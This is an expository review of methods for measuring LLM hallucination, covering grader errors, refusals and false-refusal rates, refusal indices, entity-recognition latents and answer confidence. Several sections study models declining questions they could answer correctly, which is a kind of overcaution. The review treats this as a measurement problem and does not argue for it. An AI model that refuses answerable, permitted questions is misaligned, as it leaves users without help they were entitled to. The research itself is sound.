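A common rule counts a reply as false if *F* is below 0.3. Suppose the gold answer is "jockey". The reply "Dominick Bellizzi was a jockey" has five words, one of which matches, so *P* is 0.2, *R* is 1 and *F* is 0.4/1.2, or 0.33, which passes. "Dominick Bellizzi was an American jockey" has six words, so it scores 0.29 and fails. A correct reply of *n* words scores 2/(*n* + 1) against a one-word gold answer. With the 0.5 cut-off that some researchers use, even a correct four-word reply fails.

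The same rule is lenient about names. If a model names Gary Kurtz, the producer of *Star Wars*, as the producer of *Big*, the reply "Gary Kurtz" scores 0.5 against "Gary Ross" because one of the two words matches.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects research on hallucination detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, then labelled the answers with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. Three people also marked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which the two graders disagreed. Both graders caught 96% of the answers that people considered false. But people considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L flagged to be false, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. (One passage of the paper credits ROUGE-L with high precision, which its own table contradicts.) Because of how the sample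 was chosen, these figures exaggerate how often either grader is wrong in normal use.

The choice of grader changed the detectors' results considerably. One simple detector uses perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the words it produced. On Mistral's answers to a set of real Google queries, this detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L's labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's, a drop of 31%. Janiak and colleagues report the drop as 45.9% because they divide by the lower figure.

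The ranking of the detectors changed too. A measure called eRank was the best of six with ROUGE-L's labels, at 0.925, but fell to 0.678 with the model grader's. Semantic entropy rose from fourth to first, with 0.729. On Llama's answers, though, some detectors did slightly better with the model grader than with ROUGE-L.

Length seems to explain a good part of this. Replies of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were true or false. Several detectors' scores also depend on length, and eRank had a correlation of 0.80 with it for Mistral. If the detector and the labels both depend on length, they will agree even when neither reflects whether the reply is true. Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this by duplicating sentences in Mistral's replies. Four repetitions raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any new claims. Still, false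 answers also tended to be longer when GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, so the link between length and error isn't purely a product of ROUGE-L.

### Model graders and what they count as false

A model grader can identify "science fiction" and "science fiction film" as the same genre. Its instructions determine how it treats additional information. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two criteria that researchers often confuse. They call the gold answers the reference, *R*, and treat a reply as a set of claims.

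- **Reference faithfulness:** the reply is a hallucination if it contains any claim *c* that *R* does not support (*R* ⊭ *c*).
- **Factual correctness:** the reply is a hallucination if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts (*R* ⊨ ¬*c*), or a specific checkable claim, such as a name or date, that is false.

A claim can lack support without being contradicted. For George Rankin, the Australian politician, the reference is just "politician", and the criteria give these results:

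| Reply | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Politician." | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "An Australian politician." | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "A Canadian politician." | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "A composer." | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The criteria give different results only for "an Australian politician", where the model added something true that isn't in the gold answer. When gold answers are one or two words long, this will happen with any model that tends to elaborate.

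Valjakka and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answer the same 300 questions, drawn from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and TruthfulQA (which invites common misconceptions). One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, comparing each with the reference answer and consulting outside sources such as Wikipedia when the reference wasn't enough to decide. By these labels, 44.7% of Llama's answers, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's contained a hallucination.

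A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3%. Some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random while keeping their own total for each label. Since each annotator called a little under half the answers hallucinations, *p*ₑ is about 0.50, and κ is about (0.903 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.81. Valjakka and colleagues report 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

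Two people with access to the web disagreed on about one answer in ten, so it is unreasonable to expect an automatic grader to do much better. People agree more when someone has already done the research. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) gave two annotators verified answers with supporting evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models.

Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models grade the 900 answers with different prompts. In the faithfulness prompt, they told the models to flag any claim that the reference did not support. In the factual-correctness prompt, they explained that a claim can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B's 300 answers. The annotator had accepted 166 of these and labelled the other 134 as hallucinations. In the last two columns, the value before the arrow is for the faithfulness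 prompt and the value after it is for the factual-correctness prompt.

| Grader | Kappa, faithfulness | Kappa, factual correctness | Acceptable answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 | 0.779 | 110 → 20 | 1 → 13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 | 0.756 | 70 → 15 | 3 → 21 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.536 | 0.655 | 58 → 23 | 13 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 27 → 17 | 16 → 18 |
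| Gemma-2-9B | 0.567 | 0.591 | 52 → 23 | 14 → 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.483 | 96 → 42 | 12 → 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 | 0.303 | 59 → 13 | 36 → 85 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged two thirds of the acceptable answers. It flagged 144 of 147 answers from Mistral, with a kappa of 0.021. Claude Opus 4.7 did far better with the same prompt, so a capable grader may or may not produce good labels. Perhaps GPT-5.4 applied the instruction more literally, but Valjakka and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

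The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and laid out as a decision tree, which might have helped by itself, so they gave GPT-5-mini a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual-correctness prompt. Over all 900 answers, the faithfulness prompt had a kappa of 0.409 in its short form and 0.305 in its structured form, while the factual-correctness prompt had 0.714 and 0.739. The criterion therefore affected kappa much more than the layout did. When they removed the added material from answers, the share of acceptable answers that the faithfulness prompt flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

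This is strong evidence that a grader's instructions can cause most of its errors. But the better prompt doesn't fix faulty gold answers. Under that prompt, the grader must still flag an answer whose main point differs from the gold answer. Since "judge" differs from "politician", a grader that followed the prompt would probably reject a true answer about Mansfield.

Valjakka and colleagues also apply their definition of factual correctness to the whole reply. If a model says that George Rankin was a politician born in 1890, they count the reply as a hallucination because he was born in 1887. Someone studying why models get occupations wrong would count the same reply as correct, because it gives the right occupation.

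The numbers may not apply to PopQA either. The generation limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and agreement was worse on long answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Most PopQA replies can be very short, so 4–5% is probably the better estimate, though it doesn't account for PopQA's ambiguous names.

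### How many of the "wrong" answers are right?

An error rate of 5% sounds tolerable. How much damage it does depends on the model that gave the answers. Suppose a model attempts every question and is right on a share *a* of them. The grader rejects a share *r* of the true answers and accepts a share *e* of the false ones. The proportion of the "wrong" group that is in fact correct is

*c* = *ar*/[*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)].

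If a grader rejects 5% of true answers and never accepts a false one, then for a model that is right on 35% of questions, as GPT-3 was on PopQA, *c* is 0.0175/(0.0175 + 0.65), or 2.6%. For a model that is right on 90%, it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.10), or 31%. On 14,000 questions, the weaker model's "wrong" group would have 9,345 answers, including 245 true ones, and the stronger model's would have 2,030, including 630 true ones. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but the stronger model gives more true answers and fewer false ones, so wrongly rejected answers make up a larger share of its "wrong" group.

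Weak models have the opposite problem. If a grader accepts 5% of false answers and rejects no true ones, most of the damage is in the "correct" group:

| Model's true accuracy | "Wrong" answers that are right, if *r* = 5% and *e* = 0 | "Correct" answers that are false, if *r* = 0 and *e* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.9% | 22% |
| 35% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 31% | 0.6% |

The small models that researchers often use for this work typically score around 15%. With so few correct answers, a substring grader that accepts "composer" as an actress's occupation could easily contaminate the "correct" group with wrong answers. Lucky guesses would add to the problem, since even a perfect grader accepts them.

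Real graders can have an error rate above 5% in one direction and below 5% in the other. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels for 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. GPT-5-mini rejected 8.5% of the answers that people considered correct, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased, and accepted 0.46% of those that people considered false. If the same rates held on PopQA, correct answers would make up 4.4% of the "wrong" group for the model with 35% accuracy and 43% for the model with 90% accuracy.

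If grading errors were random, they would make real differences look smaller. Suppose a detector ranks every false answer above every correct one, so its AUROC should be 1. If 31% of the answers graded wrong are actually correct, those answers will rank above a random correct answer only half the time. The measured AUROC will then be 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.85.

Grading errors tend to concentrate on shared names, long or hedged replies, and relations like occupation that allow several true answers. These errors can create a spurious difference between answers labelled correct and answers labelled wrong. For example, if a grader rejects true answers about people with common names, a probe can score above chance by detecting common names in the question rather than confabulation.

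Contamination by grading errors also varies within one model's results. Accuracy rises with popularity, so an answer marked wrong is most likely to be a grading error when the subject is famous. These errors also look the most interesting, because one would expect the model to know the answer. It is therefore worth reading the model's answer before trying to explain the error. For example, a model marked wrong on Poe's occupation may have answered "writer", which is correct.

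### Checking a set of labels

A researcher can estimate how often answers are mislabelled by marking some of them by hand. It is best to draw separate random samples from the "wrong" and "correct" groups, for example 200 from each, since a single sample may contain few answers from the smaller group. If 10 of the 200 "wrong" answers are right, the estimate of *c* is 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points. If none are right, *c* could still be as high as about 1.5%.

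The people marking the sample shouldn't see the grader's labels, and they should look up the subject instead of relying on the gold answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) had people check labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotators agreed with Gemini on all 200 examples in a test that only required telling refusals from hallucinations. In another check, they used the dataset's gold answer as their reference, which can catch Gemini misreading a reply but can't reveal a questionable gold answer, such as the one for *Big*.

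Results from the two samples should appear separately, because an overall agreement rate can hide that a grader errs mostly in one direction. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5-mini agreed with people on 95.3% of the TruthfulQA answers, but nearly all its mistakes were rejections of true answers.

The next step is to repeat the whole analysis with a second grader, preferably a model from another family that produced none of the answers. If a detector's lead disappears, as eRank's did, the result depended on the labels. A few easy examples are not enough to validate the new grader. All seven of Valjakka and colleagues' graders passed a test of six simple cases, but one of them, Llama-3-8B, then missed 85 of the 134 hallucinations in its own answers. Running the analysis on only the replies that both graders label the same way is also useful, though this may remove difficult cases that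 a theory of confabulation ought to cover.

Two graders that use the same gold answers will share the errors in them. For PopQA, a researcher can address this by searching Wikidata for other people or works with the same name. The researcher can then drop the question about Jim Brown, whose namesake had a different job, and keep the one about John Floyd.

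## Refusals and how they change which answers remain

Even a perfect grader can only mark the answers that a model gives. When a model replies "I don't know who that is" to the question about Dominick Bellizzi, the reply doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have said "jockey" or "composer". Researchers can therefore study only the wrong answers that a model doesn't withhold, and two models with the same knowledge can withhold very different ones.

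### Two models that know the same things

Two hypothetical models have learned the answers to the same 400 of 1,000 questions and guess correctly 5% of the time on the other 600. Model A answers everything and gets 430 right, including 30 lucky guesses, and 570 wrong. Model B declines 500 of the questions whose answers it hasn't learned and, by mistake, 40 of those whose answers it has. It answers the remaining 360 learned questions correctly and guesses on the other 100, getting 5 right, for a total of 365 correct answers and 95 wrong ones.

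Model A answers 57% of the questions it attempts incorrectly, compared with 21% for model B, although B has no more factual knowledge than A. Lucky guesses make up 7% of A's correct answers and 1.4% of B's.

If B declined its unknown questions at random, its 95 errors would be a smaller sample of the errors A makes. This no longer holds when refusals depend on the subject. Suppose half of the questions are about obscure subjects and half about famous ones, and both models have learned the answers to 100 of the obscure questions and 300 of the famous ones. B declines 380 unknown questions in the obscure half and 120 in the famous half. All 40 of its mistaken refusals are in the obscure half.

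| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers, obscure subjects | 500 | 80 |
| Wrong among them | 380 (76%) | 19 (24%) |
| Attempted answers, famous subjects | 500 | 380 |
| Wrong among them | 190 (38%) | 76 (20%) |

A's attempted answers are wrong twice as often on obscure subjects as on famous ones. B's show almost no such difference, although B's knowledge depends just as much on popularity. Two thirds of A's errors are about obscure subjects, compared with a fifth of B's. A researcher who used B's errors to study why models confabulate would mostly see errors about famous people, and might conclude that obscurity has little effect.

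### Refusal rates, false refusals and error rates

The refusal rate is the share of all questions that the model declines, which is 54% for B. It doesn't show which questions those are. A hypothetical Model C with the same knowledge might also decline 54% of the questions, but pick them at random. It would decline 216 questions it knows the answer to and 324 it doesn't, and 57% of its attempted answers would be wrong, the same as if it had never declined anything.

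The error rate among attempts is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions attempted. On a 1,000-question test, a model can reduce this rate to zero by answering one easy question correctly and declining the other 999.

The false refusal rate is the share of known questions that a model declines. Model B declines 40 of 400, so its rate is 10%. Model A never declines, so its rate is zero.

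For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, *c*, and the share of attempts that are correct, *c*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the refusal rate. This simplifies to 2*c*/(2 − *r*). Model A scores 0.43 and Model B scores 0.50. A model that never declines and gets half of the questions right would also score 0.50, so the F-score can't separate knowledge from caution either.

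False refusals, in which a model declines a question it could have answered correctly, are the hardest responses to measure because nobody has a list of the questions a real model can answer. A researcher can either assume the model could have answered the questions it declined, or make it answer them and count how many it gets right.

### HalluLens and the assumption that models know Wikipedia

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, took the first route. Their benchmark includes PreciseWikiQA, a set of 5,000 questions generated anew for each evaluation. Bang and colleagues start with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages and sort them into ten levels of difficulty by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely a page is linked to all the others. They draw 500 pages from each level. For each page, a language model reads a random section, writes a question about it, and in a separate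 step answers the question from the section. One question is who played flute on "Living in the Material World". They discard questions with answers longer than ten words. In a subset they checked, 97.2% of the gold answers were correct.

One paper counts every refusal as a false refusal, on the grounds that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and an ideal model would therefore answer every question. By this rule, Model B's false refusal rate would be 54% instead of 10%.

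These are some of their results for models from 2024, in percent. The last column follows from the first two.

| Model | Declined | Wrong among attempts | Correct among all questions | Wrong among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 48.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0 | 37.3 | 30.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 | 11.6 |
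| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 85.2 | 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 43.3 |

The assumption that models know what they have read is too strong. Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of the questions and got almost half of the rest wrong, even though it presumably attempted the questions that were easiest for it. It can't have known the answers to most of the questions it declined, so the first column is better read as an ordinary refusal rate.

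Llama-3.3-70B got 40% of all questions right, against 30% for Llama-3.1-70B, but half of its attempts were wrong, against 37%. A difference in how readily the models refuse could explain why the newer one looks both more knowledgeable and more error-prone. Llama-3.3-70B attempted an additional 32% of the questions, which added 10 percentage points of correct answers and 22 points of wrong ones. If it attempted every question that the older model attempted, and did equally well on those, it was right on about 30% of the additional questions. The two models may differ in other ways, but these figures can be explained without assuming that the newer one knows less or is more prone to invent answers.

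The results by difficulty partly resemble Model B's. Llama and Claude models declined more often on the hardest level. Llama-3.1-405B's error rate among attempts stayed about the same from the hardest level to the easiest, even though it gave more correct answers on the easier ones. We would expect this if its refusals removed most of the errors it would have made on obscure pages. But Claude 3 Sonnet declined as often overall and still made more errors on obscure pages, so we can't tell from the refusal rate alone how much of the popularity effect refusals have removed.

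Errors in recognising refusals can also matter far more for a cautious model. Bang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B as the grader and found it about 97% accurate at judging whether a reply was a refusal. Out of 5,000 questions, Llama-3.1-8B attempted about 845 and declined the rest. If the grader mistook 3% of the refusals for attempts, about 125 of those 845 attempts would really be refusals, and most would be counted as wrong answers. For GPT-4o, which declined only about 200 questions, the same error rate would add about six false attempts.

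Another HalluLens test avoids the uncertainty about what a model has learned by asking about things that don't exist, such as an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". There is nothing to know about them, so a refusal is always right. The test therefore cleanly measures whether a model declines when it should, but it yields no correct answers to compare with the invented ones.

### When refusals share a label with wrong answers

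Researchers who build hallucination detectors sometimes group refusals with wrong answers. In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe that combines the hidden states from all layers at the end of a reply. They wanted to find a factually correct reply whenever the model could produce one, so they trained the probe to separate correct replies from all other replies, including refusals.

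Merging refusals with wrong answers is sensible for a system that has to choose between several replies, but it can make a detector appear to detect confabulation when it doesn't. In Model B's merged group, 540 of the 635 replies are refusals. A probe that ranked every refusal above every correct answer but couldn't tell wrong answers from correct ones would have an AUROC of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.93, on this group. In Kazei's sample from Qwen3-1.7B, where refusals would be about a quarter of the merged group, the same probe would still reach 0.63.

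Suresh and colleagues checked for this risk by searching the replies for phrases such as "don't know", "cannot" and "unable". When each model gave its single most probable reply to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, at most 1.4% of replies contained such a phrase. When the models sampled their replies with some randomness, the figure rose to at most 10%. These figures slightly overestimate refusals, because the search also matched an answer about the song "Can't Hold Me Down". On a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's most probable replies contained a phrase from the list, but "cannot" was often part of the argument rather than a refusal.

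The merged label probably did little harm to their results on factual questions, because most of the models they used, all with at most 8 billion parameters, hardly ever declined to answer. If the same rule were applied to a model as cautious as Claude 3 Haiku was on SimpleQA, about four fifths of its "hallucinations" would be replies that claimed nothing false.

Grouping refusals with correct answers, because neither contains a false claim, creates the opposite mixture. A probe can then score well by detecting refusals. Dropping the refusals avoids both mixtures, but Model B would still have only the 95 errors it gave instead of refusing.

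### Prompts that invite "I don't know"

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on the prompt. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, gave models SimpleQA questions with four prompts. Each prompt contained ten example questions with replies, of which zero, one, four or six were "UNANSWERED". The most cautious prompt also told the model that it preferred to say it didn't know "rather than risking a wrong answer".

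Even the least cautious prompt told the model to answer only if it was confident, but none of its ten examples showed a refusal. This suggests that much of the prompt's effect came from the examples, though Pan, Xu and colleagues changed the wording and the examples together, so we can't separate their effects.

The changes from the least to the most cautious runs are given here as percentages of each measure's average. Across five open models, the refusal rate rose by 98% on average, the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 80%, and the share of attempted answers that were correct rose by 49%. These changes occurred even though the information stored in the models was the same in every run.

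Their comparison of individual answers is more useful for research on confabulation. When a model answered the same question under two prompts, its answers were either both correct or both wrong more than 90% of the time. So the prompt mostly changed which questions the model answered, and only occasionally changed whether its answers were correct.

The 15 solved examples in Mallen and colleagues' PopQA prompts included no refusals. A model given 15 confident answers tends to produce another, so the resulting wrong answers probably include many that a chatbot would withhold if its instructions allowed it to. Such a prompt is convenient for studying what a model produces when it has no knowledge, but it is a poor choice for studying why a model answers when it could have declined, because the prompt itself encourages answering.

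The same model can have very different refusal rates in different studies. Pan, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of SimpleQA questions, while in the *FlagEval Findings Report* it abstained on only 14.7% of questions about rare facts. The studies used different questions and prompts, so these figures don't contradict each other, but they show that the model has no fixed refusal rate.

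### Do models decline the questions they would get wrong?

To find out, Pan, Xu and colleagues made models answer the questions they had declined. In the first pass, the model could either answer or decline. In the second, they repeated only the declined questions, with a prompt that told the model never to reply "UNANSWERED". Model B would produce these counts:

| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
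| Declined at first, then made to answer | 475 | 65 |
| Answered at first | 95 | 365 |

Of the 65 correct answers in the top row, 40 were to questions B knew and 25 were lucky guesses. This method would put B's false refusals at 65 of 430, or 15%, although B declined 10% of the questions it knew. The method avoids HalluLens's assumption about Wikipedia but counts some guesses as knowledge.

Pan, Xu and colleagues use these four counts to calculate a Refusal Index, which estimates the rank correlation between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that it would get it wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline questions that it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

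A single run shows only whether the model declined, not how close it came to declining. They therefore treat each refusal as the result of a hidden score passing a threshold, and each error as the result of another. They assume that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*, and find the *ρ* that makes the four observed counts most likely. The index is then

ρₛ = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

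For Model B, *ρ* is about 0.88 and the index about 0.87. Model C, which declines at random, has an index of about 0.

No real model in their study came close to Model B. These are some of the SimpleQA results, with the first three columns in percent:

| Model | Declined | Correct among all questions | Correct among attempts | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 9 | 58 | 0.52 |
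| Qwen2.5-72B | 74 | 5 | 20 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 36 | 38 | 59 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 19 | 32 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 34 | 36 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41 | 8 | 14 | 0.12 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B were right on almost the same share of their attempts, but Qwen3-235B gave four times as many correct answers. The two Gemini models declined about equally often, and the smaller one chose much less well what to decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared the top score of 0.52. (The row for Gemma-3-12B contains a mistake, because the confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.19 but the estimate is 0.25.)

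Models tend to decline questions they would get wrong, but not reliably. Because the refusals aren't random, the remaining errors aren't a fair sample of all the errors a model could make. The tendency is also far too weak to ensure that a model answers only the questions whose answers it has learned.

More cautious prompts hardly improved the models' choice of which questions to answer. Averaged over the five open models, the index rose by only 7% of its mean between the least and the most cautious prompt, though for Gemma-3-12B it rose by 42%. Qwen3-32B had an index of 0.34 whether or not it reasoned before answering. More knowledgeable models weren't much better at choosing either, as the share of correct answers explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The developer mattered more. Both Claude models had a higher index than their accuracy would suggest, and all the Gemini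 and GPT-4.1 models had a lower one.

Pan, Xu and colleagues checked the index against a more compute-intensive method, asking each question 100 times and counting refusals. The index had a correlation of 0.85 with the AUROC from this method. A normal distribution also fitted the counts better on average than three alternatives, although two of the alternatives fitted better in about a third of individual cases. The index seems sound for comparing models, but its absolute value is harder to interpret. On a different mixture of factual questions, how often Qwen3-32B attempted a question predicted its correct answers with an AUROC above 0.91, which looks much better than an index of 0.34.

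A second pass would help researchers studying confabulation by recovering the answers that the model withheld. If the withheld errors resemble the volunteered ones, selection matters less. But the agreement of more than 90% between prompts covers only questions that the model attempted under both, so it doesn't show that a forced answer matches what the model would have said by choice. A forced answer is also not quite a confabulation, since the prompt forbids the model to admit ignorance. It is safer to keep forced answers in a separate group.

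### Signals for known and unknown names

To decline the right questions, a model needs some internal sign of whether it can answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

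They then examined the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a hidden state *x* from a few directions, out of a long list of possible ones:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

Each *d* is a direction, each *a* is how strongly that direction is active, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises every active direction, so most of the strengths are zero for any given word. Researchers hope the few active directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. Ferrando and colleagues call the directions latents.

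For each latent, they took the share of known entities on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown ones. A latent that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. They wanted a signal that didn't depend on the type of entity, so they chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They then repeated the search for unknown entities with the subtraction reversed. The best latents were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores peaked around layer 9.

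The known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity latents were also active more often, and the known-entity latents less often, on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

#### What happened when they changed the signals

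Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these latents affect refusals by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state (*x* + *αd*) at the end of the name and in the tokens that close the user's message. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown entities.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. As a control, ten random latents were added at the same strength. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but the model did answer a previously declined question about "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist.

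They also changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction. For a weight matrix *W* and a direction *d* of length 1, the new matrix is *W* − *Wd*ᵀ*d*, which removes the part of each row that points along *d*. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the additions alone because it suggests that the model was already using the direction.

The unknown-entity direction also seems to affect recall. When Gemma answers a question about a known entity, components called attention heads copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that the direction reduced these heads' attention to the name. Pushing the model in that direction may therefore make it decline partly by blocking recall of the fact.

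At *α* between 400 and 550, the additions were about twice the length of the hidden state, so they show what the direction can do more clearly than how much it normally does. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kazei's gentler steering, mentioned earlier, left most of Gemma 2 2B's refusals in place, which fits the small effect of the known-entity direction here.

It's also unclear whether the "known" signal reflects available facts or only familiar names, since either would produce the same results. Most of the known entities presumably appeared often in the model's training data, and "Joordan" is an unusual spelling. Separating the two explanations would require familiar names with missing facts, and many of those were in the middle group that Ferrando and colleagues discarded. They also acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, since a model can guess some facts about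 an unknown entity.

### Declining as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who work at Anthropic, studied the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how features, which are similar to Ferrando and colleagues' latents, influence each other as the model produces a reply. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a collection of paper summaries, they found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A "known entity" feature suppresses the refusal when the model recognises a name, and the model can hallucinate when this feature activates by mistake.

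On this account, a model refuses by default and answers only when the feature suppresses the refusal. The usual picture is the reverse, with a model starting to answer and stopping if it detects that it lacks the answer. An unfamiliar name like "George Rankin" doesn't activate the feature, so the model refuses. A model will almost certainly recognise the film *Big*, which suppresses the refusal, but it may never have learned who produced it. It then has to give a name based on whatever else it has learned, perhaps that of another well-known producer.

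If recognising the name leads a model to answer instead of refusing, refusals will remove most errors about unfamiliar subjects and leave errors about familiar subjects whose facts the model lacks. This is how Model B ended up with four fifths of its errors in the famous half. Errors collected from a model like this would overstate how often confabulation involves a familiar name, compared with errors from a model that answers everything.

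*Seven Mental* reports that Lindsey and colleagues tested their findings by suppressing and injecting features, and that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in some replies, but it doesn't show how many of Claude 3.5 Haiku's hallucinations on ordinary questions come from mistaken recognition.

There is little reason to expect every model to have the same default. Without intervention, Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about unknown entities in every category, but Kazei reports that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default, and developers differ in how they train models to decline. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents with sparse autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before its chat training, and the same latents changed refusals in the chat version. They suggest that chat training used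 an existing signal. If so, two models could have similar signals for familiar names but opposite defaults, because their developers trained them to use those signals differently.

A refusal can also depend on the role a prompt gives the model, rather than on a name or a missing fact. In another study published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27 to 3√3 when it had no special instructions. When the prompt began by telling it that it was a preschool student, it replied "I don't know!" and offered to play with blocks instead. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, but a grader would record a correct answer in the first and a refusal in the second.

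## What it means for a wrong answer to be confident

After setting the refusals aside, a researcher still has a mixture of hesitant and confident wrong answers. But "confident" has several meanings. If a model says that Dominick Bellizzi, the jockey, was a composer, its answer may be confident in any of these ways:

- The wording is assertive ("He was a composer"), without a "perhaps" or an "I think".
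- The model assigned a high probability to the words of the answer.
- The model gives the same answer each time someone repeats the question.
- The model states a high percentage when someone asks how sure it is.

Defining a confabulation as a wrong answer stated as fact means judging confidence only by the wording, which reveals little in many experiments. For example, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, told chat models to reply with "only the entity name". A reply like "composer" has no room for a hedge, so every wrong answer looks equally assertive, and researchers need another measure of confidence.

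### The probability of an answer

A model produces a reply one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as replies get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For a reply of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

*p̄* = exp[(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

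Suppose "composer" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.99. Their product is 0.594, and *p̄* is the square root, 0.77.

Farquhar and colleagues average in the same way, but acknowledge that the method has little theoretical justification. One problem is that most of the uncertainty about a name is usually in its first token, so the later tokens raise the average. If the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.82 and the other three are certain to follow, *p̄* is 0.82^(1/4), or about 0.95, the same as for a one-token answer with a probability of 0.95. By contrast, full sentences get a lower *p̄*, even if the fact itself is not in doubt, because the model could have phrased them in many ways.

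### Semantic entropy

To calculate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and had another language model group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

*SE* = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

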